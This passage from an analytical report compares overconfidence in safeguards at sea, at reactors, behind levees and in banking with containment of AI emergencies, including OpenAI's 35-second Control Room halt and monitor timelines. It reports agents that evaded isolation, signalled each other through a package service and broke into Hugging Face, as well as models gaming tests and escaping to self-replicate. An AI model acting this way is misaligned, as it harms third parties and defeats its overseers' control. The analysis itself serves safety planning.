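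AI developers can also separate their safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, would divide safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a way to separate two models inside one product. One model reads outside documents but cannot act, and passes only a structured summary to a second model, which can act but never sees the documents. Malicious instructions in a document therefore reach only the model that cannot act on them. However, an attack that gets through the link between the models leaves only one layer of defence.

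Developers can already arrange this kind of separation and give a different team or an outside organisation control over shutting a model down, but maintaining the separation takes discipline. If a company runs its model, monitor and shutdown controls on the same computers, a single failure could disable all three.

Testing is the most readily available of the three, provided developers test their safeguards together. Yang added a set of rules that cut the share of dangerous actions missed by the rule layer alone from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. When combined with any three of the judges, the new rules caught nothing more, because the judges had already caught all the additional cases.

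A test with 560 cases, like Yang's, can reveal only large overlaps. It could easily detect a β of 46 per cent, but it would probably miss a shared cause at the break-even level in the four-layer example, which would occur about once in 12,500 occasions. Developers can run far more tests on software than engineers can run on reactors, so small overlaps are easier to detect in AI.

More tests help only if they resemble real use. The IAEA guide describes a component that passed its tests and then failed in a real emergency because the tests did not reproduce emergency conditions. Every component of the same design would have failed with it. An AI model that behaved well only when it detected a test would create the same problem, and repeating the test thousands of times would not reveal it.

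## Whether protection leads people to neglect preparation

Safeguards can also fail together because people trust one of them too much. If a shipping company is so sure its ships will stay afloat that it provides too few lifeboats, the hull and the lifeboats fail in the same accident, although no physical cause connects the two failures. Critics of layered safety suspect that this is common, and that each new layer of prevention makes people less willing to prepare for its failure.

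After an accident, any missing preparation looks like complacency. To show that false confidence caused it, critics need evidence, ideally from documents written before the accident, that the people in charge believed the protection would hold and prepared less for that reason. The belief must also have been stronger than the protection warranted. Suppose better construction cuts a ship's chance of sinking from one voyage in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Each lifeboat then saves a tenth as many lives on average, and an owner who carries fewer to save money may be acting reasonably. If the owner carries fewer because he believes the chance is one in 10,000 when it is still one in 1,000, he has false confidence.

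### The Titanic's lifeboats

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, it had 2,201 people aboard and lifeboat places for 1,178. Confidence in the ship's design seems to have been to blame for the shortage, since Rule 12 of the Board of Trade, the British department that regulated shipping, let a ship with efficient watertight compartments carry only half the additional boats and rafts it would otherwise have needed.

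But Rule 12 never applied to the Titanic. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry (1912), in *Board of Trade's Administration*, found that the owners had never asked the Board to approve the ship's compartments, and that shipowners used the rule too rarely for it to matter. A witness told the Inquiry that the rule's standard for compartments was well above what a ship needed for its ordinary passenger certificate, which may partly explain why shipowners rarely used it.

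The law required so few boats because it relied on an old table. In 1894 the Board had set the minimum by tonnage, in steps that ended at "10,000 and upwards". The largest emigrant steamer then afloat was 12,952 tons, while the Titanic was 46,328. Any ship in the top step needed 5,500 cubic feet of boats, and an emigrant ship had to add three-quarters as much again. At 10 cubic feet per person, that made room for

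5,500 × 1.75 ÷ 10 ≈ 962 people.

| For a ship of the Titanic's size | People |
|---|---|
| Places required if Rule 12 had applied | 756 |
| Places required under a July 1911 proposal, with good compartments and wireless | 830 |
| Places required by the 1894 rules | 962 |
| Places the Titanic carried | 1,178 |
| People aboard when it sank | 2,201 |
| Places required by German rules, with an allowance for compartments | 3,198 |
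| People the ship could legally carry | 3,547 |

Sir Alfred Chalmers, who advised the Board on nautical matters until 1911, explained in the *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers* why nobody had extended the table for 18 years. He said that Atlantic liners had the best safety record of any form of travel, that ships were getting stronger and better divided into compartments, and that agreed routes kept them away from ice and fog. He also doubted that more boats would help, because a crew could launch only sixteen or so quickly and the extra sailors needed to man more would have nothing else to do. He called the commercial cost "subsidiary". Even after the disaster he would not have extended the table, and he thought fewer boats might have saved just as many people because the officers would have taken more care to fill them.

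Chalmers was defending his own advice, so his testimony alone is weak evidence of what he believed before the disaster. Documents from 1911 are better evidence. In February of that year William Archer, the Board's principal ship surveyor, proposed a much larger minimum, which would have given the Titanic about 2,493 places. But he also proposed a bigger reduction for ships with good compartments, which would have cut the figure to about 1,750. He wanted to encourage owners to build ships that would act as their own lifeboats. In July the Board's advisory committee went further. Its *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* proposed exempting ships with good compartments and wireless from carrying any additional boats, to encourage ships "as unsinkable as possible". The Titanic could then have sailed legally with 830 places, fewer than it had.

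The Board had not adopted either proposal by the time the ship sank, and both its surveyor and its committee then changed their minds. In the *Testimony of William D. Archer*, the surveyor said that Rule 12 should be dropped. The Spectator (1912) reported that by August 1912 the committee wanted boats for everyone aboard. But three weeks after the sinking, according to Hansard (1912), an MP asked whether the inquiry would concentrate on compartments instead of boats, which he thought were often little use in a shipwreck.

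These documents show that officials trusted the compartments and were ready to require fewer boats because of them, but not that this trust alone caused the shortage. German regulators made a similar allowance for compartments, but the Inquiry heard that they would still have required 3,198 places. The British rules also left most ships adequately equipped. Sir Norman Hill, the advisory committee's chairman, told the Inquiry that 428 of 521 ships carried boats or rafts for everyone aboard. Much of the harm came from an outdated table, and confidence in modern ships helps to explain why nobody had updated it.

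A parliamentary committee had already recognised in 1887 that compartments should not replace lifeboats, because good compartments make boats more valuable in an accident. The crew can launch the boats only if the ship floats long enough. The inquiry's *Recommendations* (1912) called for enough boats for everyone, however well the ship was divided, and for boat drills at least once a week.

### Two nuclear accidents

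Emergency planning for American reactors had a similar history. The President's Commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that planning had been a low priority for the NRC and its predecessor because they were confident in the safeguards designed into reactors and wanted to avoid raising public concern about nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission's staff described this confidence as nearly complete. Pennsylvania had no NRC-approved emergency plan, but the plant could still operate because the NRC did not make emergency plans a condition for operating until after the accident.

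The plant's own planning covered a zone that extended only two miles, partly because of how engineers calculated its size under federal siting rules. They assumed a serious accident inside the reactor but a containment building that leaked only at its expected rate, so that people farther away would not need to leave. The emergency plan therefore relied on the containment working, although a containment failure was one of the failures that would have made the plan most necessary. During the accident, officials had to consider evacuating people as far as 20 miles away.

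The US government's audit office, the GAO, had noticed the gap without the benefit of hindsight. It visited 11 nuclear facilities and sent questionnaires to every state for its report *Areas Around Nuclear Facilities Should Be Better Prepared For Radiological Emergencies*. Most of the facilities seemed ready for a release within their own boundaries, but the GAO questioned whether the public would be adequately protected if a release spread beyond them. False confidence would produce this pattern, because people would prepare well for the accidents that the safeguards could contain and poorly for larger ones. The same pattern would also result if plant owners paid for their own staff's safety and left everyone else's to local governments with little money.

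The other reason the Commission gave, the wish to avoid public concern, is distinct from false confidence. An official may believe an evacuation drill would save lives and still cancel it because it would make the plant look dangerous. The Commission did not establish how much each motive contributed.

In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano wrote that plant operators had accepted the belief that an accident as severe as Fukushima was unthinkable, and that neither the regulators nor the government had challenged it. He concluded that Japan was not sufficiently prepared as a result.

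The report lists planning assumptions made before the tsunami. These are better evidence than its own judgement, which was published four years after the accident and cannot establish what each engineer had thought. Planners assumed that a plant would never lose all its electricity for more than a short time. They did not consider a crisis at several reactors on one site, and they made too little provision for a nuclear accident during a major natural disaster. All three happened together in 2011. But the report also describes a regulatory system that divided responsibility among several bodies, with unclear lines of authority. In such a system, preparation can fall short even when individual officials are worried, because each can reasonably think it is someone else's job.

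### Building behind levees

Flood defences provide better measurements than inquiries do, because researchers can count the buildings that go up behind them. Geographers call this growth the levee effect. Suppose a levee reduces the annual chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, and a flood would destroy £100 million of buildings. Average losses fall from £5 million a year to £1 million. If the safer land then attracts so much development that a flood would destroy £500 million of buildings, average losses return to £5 million a year. Floods are now rarer, but each one does five times as much damage and leaves far more people needing rescue.

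Nicholas Pinter (2005), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back on U.S. Floodplains*, reported that builders had put up about 28,000 new homes around St Louis on land that the Mississippi flooded in 1993. Much of this land was behind new or enlarged levees. The builders and buyers almost certainly remembered the flood, but they may have trusted the levees to prevent another.

Towns also grow for reasons unrelated to levees, so it is more informative to compare floodplains with the land around them. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared American floodplains before and after levees were built. Urban growth sped up about twice as much on the floodplains as in the surrounding counties. This does not prove that levees caused all the extra growth, because governments are more likely to build them where they expect a town to expand.

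The levee effect is good evidence that protection changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that it makes people neglect preparation. Someone may buy a cheap house close to work knowing that the levee in front of it could fail. To show neglect, researchers would also have to find that residents bought less flood insurance or that the town's evacuation plans did not keep up with its population. Either way, a rescue service that was adequate when the levee was built may be much too small for the population 20 years later.

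### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He describes three ways in which duplicate safeguards of many kinds can backfire.

Adding backups can increase risk through a hidden common cause, where a single failure defeats all of them. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching fire and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 101 in 100,000. A second engine reduces it to about 2.1 in 100,000, because both engines rarely stop together. A third raises it to 3 in 100,000, because it adds another possible fire when the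 risk from engines stopping is already close to zero. A traitor in a guard force is the equivalent of an engine fire. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for the attackers, a force of five has a 5 per cent chance of including a traitor, and a force of 20 has an 18 per cent chance.

People also shirk when they think somebody else will act. A guard who hears a strange noise, for example, may assume that a colleague is already checking it.

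The last, overcompensation, is closest to the charge of false confidence. Managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work, such as opening another facility that terrorists could attack, until the added danger fully offsets the added protection.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that do not affect one another. But Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that Sagan had given a warning without showing that more guards would actually do harm. No public data existed on how strong the effects were, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried reducing it by 15 per cent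 of its current value instead, and then by only 5 per cent. If n guards each succeed with probability e, the chance that at least one of them stops the attack is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives these results:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15 per cent | Each loses 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
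| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard makes the site slightly less secure, and adding a sixth leaves it with no protection. Bunn thought this implausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. Under the mildest assumption, adding guards keeps improving security until almost no further improvement is possible.

Larger forces may also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight if they had more colleagues. One traitor among five guards could decide a battle against three attackers, but would matter much less among 20. A larger force can also assign two people to every sensitive task, so that no traitor works alone. But Bunn also worried that plants that recruit in a hurry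 may check backgrounds less carefully, and that those that rely on overtime will have tired guards. There was some evidence that both had happened after 2001. He suggested using the mock attacks that plants already stage to measure how a force's size affects its performance.

A computer simulation later supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) modelled managers who have eight guards, need ten, and keep hiring until they feel secure. When the chance of infiltration rose with the size of the force, security improved at first, then fell before reaching the target. The managers responded by hiring more people, which made infiltration worse. Shirking did not backfire by itself, but it made the force so inefficient that twice the normal number of guards had only 1.1 times the power. Managers then had to hire more people to get the same protection,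 which greatly worsened the effect of infiltration.

Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. The managers opened more risky facilities and hired more guards to protect them, and security stayed close to the target. But over a longer period, this expansion used up any spare protection and left the sites vulnerable to infiltrators.

The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not whether real guards behave this way. Its main result also depends on the strong assumption that each guard becomes 20 times as likely to be an infiltrator once the force is 20 per cent larger than its managers can properly supervise. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow along with the force, security reached its target. The practical lesson is to expand checks on the guards as well as their numbers, a much milder conclusion than that more guards are dangerous. Yellman (2006),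 in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

### What drivers did with seat belts

Road safety offers far more data for testing overcompensation. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers who felt safer would drive less carefully. Fewer drivers might die, but they would kill more pedestrians, and the regulations would save few lives overall.

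American states introduced seat-belt laws at different times, which allowed researchers to test whether protected drivers take more risks. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) examined deaths both inside and outside cars. If wearing belts had made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, since belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. Belts reduced deaths overall, though they saved fewer lives than the government had estimated.

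This is strong evidence against the idea that people always use up added safety by taking more risks. It is weaker evidence about reactors or AI companies. Drivers have little to gain from recklessness, and a bad crash still hurts them even with a belt on. A company that decides it doesn't need an emergency plan saves money immediately and may operate for decades before it finds out whether it was right. Overcompensation therefore seems most likely where taking more risk is profitable, other people would suffer most of the harm, and accidents are too rare to correct anyone's beliefs. Building behind levees meets at least the first and last of these conditions.

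### Whether readiness invites risk

Supporters of prevention can make the same charge against emergency response, since people who expect to be rescued may take less care to avoid trouble. Economists call this moral hazard, and much of the best evidence for it comes from banking. Deposit insurance guarantees that people get their savings back, up to some limit, if their bank fails. This helps to prevent panics, because savers have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. But it also gives them less reason to avoid a reckless bank, which can then raise money cheaply and take large risks with it.

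Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache's *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (2002) found that, among 61 countries from 1980 to 1997, banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance, especially where governments had deregulated interest rates and institutions were weak. Cause and effect are hard to separate because countries with fragile banks may be more likely to introduce insurance. But the importance of institutions fits the theory that insurance does less harm where regulators stop banks from exploiting it.

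Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu (2014), in *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?*, found that generous deposit insurance was associated with riskier banks in the years before the global financial crisis. During the crisis, countries with deposit insurance had safer banks and more stable banking systems. The insurance helped during the crisis, although it had probably made a crisis more likely.

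In the formula from the case for prevention, moral hazard means that raising r, the share of harm that response averts, also raises p, the chance of an accident. If an emergency team would avert half the harm and nobody changes their behaviour because of it, expected harm halves. If having the team makes accidents 20 per cent more likely, expected harm is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of what it was, so the team is still well worth having. Accidents would have to become twice as likely to cancel the benefit.

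Nuclear and AI emergencies also differ from bank failures in who benefits from protection. Deposit insurance helps a bank attract money every day, including money for risky loans. An evacuation protects a reactor's neighbours, but the owner still loses the reactor. Moral hazard would be a greater danger for AI if a government promised to contain runaway models at public expense, or if a developer used the existence of an emergency team to justify weaker tests. Charging developers for the response would reduce the first problem, and the nuclear rule against using accident management to excuse a design fault deals with the second.

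### What AI companies' safety frameworks justify

Researchers can check whether frontier AI companies give good reasons for trusting their safeguards, even though there has not yet been a catastrophic failure to examine for signs of developers' overconfidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documents in which 12 companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

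Their review, published in December 2025, used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion, from no mention to the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scored more than a phrase such as "may consider". The overall score was a weighted average in which the four areas counted equally. One researcher first scored governance and another scored the other three areas, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

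The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 and Cohere lowest with 8. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54, so companies could have closed many of the gaps with methods that already existed.

The weakest parts included the reasons for believing that the layers would work:

- No company proved that its security measures or its safeguards against misuse would meet its own stated thresholds. On the safeguards against misuse, none scored above 25 per cent for such proof.
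- No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for those safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.
- The median score was 6 per cent for processes to show that a model would remain under control.
- Outside checks on whether safeguards against misuse were sufficient were almost entirely absent.
- No company committed itself to a process for discovering kinds of risk that were not already on its list.

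A company cannot show that a layer has missed its target unless the target is measurable. If a company promises in its framework that attackers will be "highly unlikely" to succeed, one reader may take this to mean that one attempt in 100 will succeed, while another may take it to mean one in a million.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had written in their frameworks, not on what they did, so a company with excellent unpublished safety work could score badly. They also checked whether a process existed rather than whether it was good, so a company could score well by setting a clear threshold that was far too lenient. They deliberately set an ambitious standard for a young industry. Some companies have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which revised its framework in February 2026.

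Low scores therefore show that the companies had not publicly justified much confidence, but they do not prove false confidence, because they do not measure how confident staff were. A developer may publish a vague framework because it trusts its safeguards too much, or because it knows they are weak and does not want to promise more than it can deliver. Competition is another explanation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both allowed them to consider what other developers were doing when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. A company might use such a clause while knowing that the result was dangerous.

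### Telling false confidence from a lack of money

The right remedy for poor preparation depends on whether the cause is underfunding or false confidence. Warning officials about complacency achieves little if they already know the danger but cannot afford the equipment, and more money does not help much if the people who control it think an accident is impossible.

An organisation that is short of money can be expected to skip expensive preparations but keep inexpensive ones, such as a list of telephone numbers, a short drill or an agreement about who gives the orders. If it neglects these too, money is probably not the main problem. Lifeboats took up deck space and needed crews, but drilling the existing crew cost little, and the Titanic inquiry still had to call for more frequent drills. Such neglect does not prove false confidence, however, because fear of alarming the public can stop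 a cheap drill as easily as an expensive one.

If false confidence leads people to neglect preparation, preparation should decline after protection improves, even when the budget stays the same, whereas if money is the cause, preparation should rise and fall with the budget. Researchers could compare towns that had recently raised their levees with similar towns that had not, and record spending on rescue services, evacuation drills and flood insurance. A decline would not be a mistake if the levees had reduced the danger by as much as residents believed, so the researchers would also need to compare those beliefs with engineers' estimates.

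An organisation can check its confidence in a safeguard more directly by recording a prediction before testing it. Suppose an AI developer's staff predict that a filter will miss one dangerous request in 1,000, but a realistic test shows that it misses one in 100. The staff were overconfident, and the company should reconsider any decision to do without an emergency team that relied on their prediction. If they had correctly predicted one in 100 and the company had still refused to pay for the team, overconfidence would not explain the refusal. The company might have lacked the money or decided that most of the harm would fall on other people.

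## Whether an AI emergency could be contained in time

Even an emergency team with good equipment and a realistic view of its safeguards may act too late. Before a response can do any good, a person or an automatic monitor has to notice the problem, someone has to decide what to do, and the action has to take effect. A response can prevent permanent harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm becomes irreversible,

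counting from the moment the event begins. If the three steps take 10, 40 and 5 minutes, responders can stop an event that becomes irreversible after an hour, but not one that becomes irreversible after half an hour. If nobody notices the event at all, the speed of the other two steps makes no difference. Being in time is also not enough by itself, because the action still has to work.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* frames the problem more broadly, as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The paper points out that the gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than that ability, although a large safety margin could absorb some of the difference. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. Response time is easier to work with because a company can run a drill to measure how long it takes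 to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. It then has to estimate only how long it would have in a real emergency.

### Why reactors usually allow more time

Even at Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami cut off nearly all the electricity within minutes, the reactors took hours or days to overheat. Reactor fuel gives off less heat over time after shutdown, so a crew that keeps the core cool for one day has an easier job the next. Responders also know where the reactor is, and engineers can calculate roughly when the cooling water will boil away.

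Some reactor accidents are much faster. The power surge that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor took seconds, leaving the operators no time to respond, so designers have to prevent accidents like that one.

An AI emergency could become harder to contain with every hour. Imagine a program whose copies double in number every hour. One copy becomes 32 after five hours and 1,024 after ten, so responders who take twice as long to start face 32 times as many copies. If they then remove a fraction f of the copies each hour while the rest go on doubling, the number changes every hour by a factor of

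2 × (1 − f).

If an AI's copies double every hour, responders have to remove more than half of them after each doubling to reduce the number. At 60 per cent, going from 1,024 copies to one takes about 31 hours. At 40 per cent, the number keeps rising. In practice, the copies would eventually run out of suitable computers, but responders could not count on that happening soon enough.

Mengesha points out that speed also makes it harder to learn from real emergencies. AI harms cross the usual boundaries between agencies, so officials could lose time working out which one should respond.

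### What responders can still do

The options depend mainly on who controls the computers that the model is running on.

| Emergency | What can still help | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses a hosted model | Blocking the user, stopping the job, withdrawing the model | The user has already received the answers |
| Weights are stolen or openly published | Patching likely targets, controlling dangerous materials, warning the public | Other people have copies |
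| A model escapes control on its developer's computers | Halting its jobs, cutting its network access, changing passwords | Data has leaked or outside systems are damaged |
| A model escapes control and runs elsewhere | Shutting down the computers or accounts it uses, patching likely targets | Copies have already acted before anyone found them |

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. This is the easiest of the four cases because the developer can refuse the next request. Some misuse becomes visible only afterwards, for example when someone divides a dangerous task among several accounts. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, the company uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for users involved in cyberattacks, work on biological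 weapons or attempts to copy its models. The reviewers can combine evidence from different accounts.

Blocking a user does not take back what the model has already told them, but there may still be time to prevent an attack. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and probably weeks of work, which gives suppliers and police a chance to intervene. A cyberattack may take only a few minutes once the attacker has working code.

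The decision to withdraw the whole model is harder, because every customer loses access. If hospitals and banks have built the model into their work, withdrawing it suddenly could itself cause an emergency. Keeping an older, less capable model ready as a substitute would reduce this harm and probably make managers less hesitant to withdraw the newer one.

The second case concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer's permission and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Once thousands of people have downloaded published weights, the developer cannot recall them. Websites can remove the file, but this only makes it harder for new people to find.

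The theft of an AI model may leave a short time to act, because the files are large. If the model's weights take up two terabytes and thieves can send out one gigabit a second, the transfer takes about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to ten megabits a second, it takes about 18 days. The limit gives the security team far longer to notice the theft, though it does not stop it. Some preventive measures are therefore valuable mainly because they make emergency response possible.

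Once a model's weights are out, responders have to protect whatever the model could be used to attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that cyber defenders have an advantage that may be brief, and should use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get the same abilities. OpenAI sells AI to defenders, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the reasoning applies whichever company's tools they use. If freely available models reach a given level of hacking ability six months after the best hosted ones, defenders have six months to fix what the hosted models can find.

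### A model outside its developer's control

A swarm of OpenAI's agents showed how a model can get out of control while still running on its developer's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but they got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into its systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, left each other messages by writing files to an internal service for distributing software packages. They also reached the internet through that service.

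On 4 July that service became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The company could halt the agents because it controlled the computers they ran on, but halting them could not repair Hugging Face's systems. After a break-in, the victim still has to find out what the intruder reached, change passwords and check for anything left behind.

A model running on someone else's computers is much harder to stop, because its developer can't shut it down directly and may not know where it is. The size of frontier models helps responders. Running one takes a lot of specialised hardware, much of it in large data centres whose owners can look for unexplained use and switch machines off. A smaller model could run in many more places, so it would be harder to find.

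If the responders cannot find every copy, governments could order network operators to block traffic or disconnect whole regions from the internet. This might slow the copies down, but it would not delete any of them. It would also interrupt hospitals, payments and deliveries, and prevent people from downloading patches that protect their computers. Responders who coordinate over the internet would lose contact with one another. A government would therefore need strong evidence before taking this step, and the copies could spread while it gathered that evidence.

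### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has published unusually precise figures for the last step, taking action. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that safety during research depends mainly on keeping models in isolated environments. If the isolation fails, the company can use a central halt system. *Control Room* explains that this system tracks research jobs that run models, including training and evaluation, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it.

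A model needs permission from the software that runs it, called the inference engine, each time it produces more output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the halt uses this:

1. A monitoring system examines what a model is doing and sends Control Room the identification number of any job that should stop.
2. Control Room marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for output, the inference engine checks its permission and refuses.

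The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engine briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The check happens in the engine, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include an off switch.

The system is also designed to fail safely. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engine rejects all the requests it covers until Control Room is working again, much as a train's air brakes come on when pressure is lost. A model therefore could not keep itself running by disabling Control Room, but an ordinary fault could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research at once.

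Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing a model from its public services and handling emergencies there. The halt stops only the model's own output, so an ordinary program that an agent has already started on an outside computer can keep running.

A large group of agents can take many actions in the 35 seconds between an order to halt and the halt itself. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in that time. People also usually take much longer than 35 seconds to give the order.

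### A hypothetical night shift

In the following timeline, every figure except the 35 seconds is invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | A research agent finds a way onto the internet |
| 02:20 | The monitor raises an alert |
| 02:30 | The engineer on duty opens the alert |
| 03:00 | The engineer rules out an authorised test and calls a manager |
| 03:30 | The agent breaks into another company and publishes its customers' medical records |
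| 04:10 | An executive orders a halt |
| 04:10:35 | The agent's output stops |

Detection took 20 minutes, the decision took 110 minutes and the halt took 35 seconds. The agent published the records after 90 minutes, so the response came about 40 minutes too late. Neither instant detection nor an instant halt would have prevented this, because the decision alone took longer than 90 minutes. If the staff had decided in half the time, the output would have stopped about 14 minutes before publication.

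A real incident in September 2026 followed a similar pattern. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitor detected a research agent's unauthorised contact with the internet within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. That delay may include both deciding to stop the job and stopping it, and a faster off switch would shorten only the second part.

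OpenAI had set itself a stricter timetable the month before, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. With a 35-second halt, the whole process should take at most 60 minutes and 35 seconds, which would have been quick enough in the invented example. If the September alert was of this most serious kind, the staff missed their target by about two hours.

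The rule is still a good one because it settles in advance what happens when people are unsure. Whoever wants an expensive job to continue has to show that it is safe, so an engineer doesn't have to justify stopping it on incomplete evidence. If the argument drags on, the job is halted.

The response timetable starts only when the monitor detects something, so a company may react within an hour to everything its monitor finds and still miss the most dangerous event. Detection may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming more difficult to oversee.

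### When a machine should give the order

A company can remove most of the decision time by letting its monitor halt jobs automatically. OpenAI does this when it detects that a model in its research environment has reached the internet. For other problems, its monitor can either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on how serious the risk seems.

The main argument against automatic halts is that most alarms are false. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which one is dangerous, and its monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous jobs but also flags one harmless job in 1,000. The monitor will raise about 11 alarms a day, ten of them false. Staff who have looked into hundreds of false alarms may take longer to deal with the next one. Mengesha notes that false alarms also damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards.

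Ten unnecessary halts a day would probably be acceptable for a research job. If each costs £2,000, the total is about £7 million a year, which is little compared with the harm a single escaped agent could do. But for a model that millions of people use, ten unnecessary withdrawals a day would make the service useless.

But the automatic action can be much smaller than a full halt. A monitor could cut off one agent's network access for an hour and leave everything else running. The company would lose an hour of that agent's work if the alarm was false, but staff would have an extra hour to decide whether to do something more drastic if it was real. This is safe only if the agent cannot do serious harm with the access it still has.

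Automatic halts are harder once employees use a model in their work. At OpenAI, a model at that stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Cutting off the model's access disrupts the staff who depend on it, and the model may also be able to affect the systems meant to stop it. A halt system that refuses all requests when it fails offers some protection against this, provided the model cannot also change the inference engine.

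### The emergency PHP patches

Organisations other than AI companies sometimes have to contain AI-related dangers. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web, in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), reported that security researchers had told the developers about the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models.

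Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This made the sites harder to attack while their owners worked to fix them.

Detection went well in this case because people who wanted to fix the flaws had found and reported them. The response was slower because PHP's developers could only publish a patch, and the owners of a huge number of websites each had to hear about it, decide that it was urgent and install it. If 95 per cent of the affected sites had installed it within a week, 3.5 per cent of all websites would still have been open to attack. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

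By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The quick response may partly explain the lack of reported mass attacks. The flaws may also have been hard to exploit on ordinary sites, or attackers may have needed more than five days.

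The PHP case is encouraging for emergencies in which defenders know what is wrong and have a tested remedy. It is weaker evidence about a model that could look for new flaws as people fixed the old ones. PHP's developers had to deal with two flaws, but defenders against such a model might have to find dozens in different programs, fix them and install the patches, all at the same time. The response would take as long as the slowest important system took to patch.

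### Deadlines for telling the authorities

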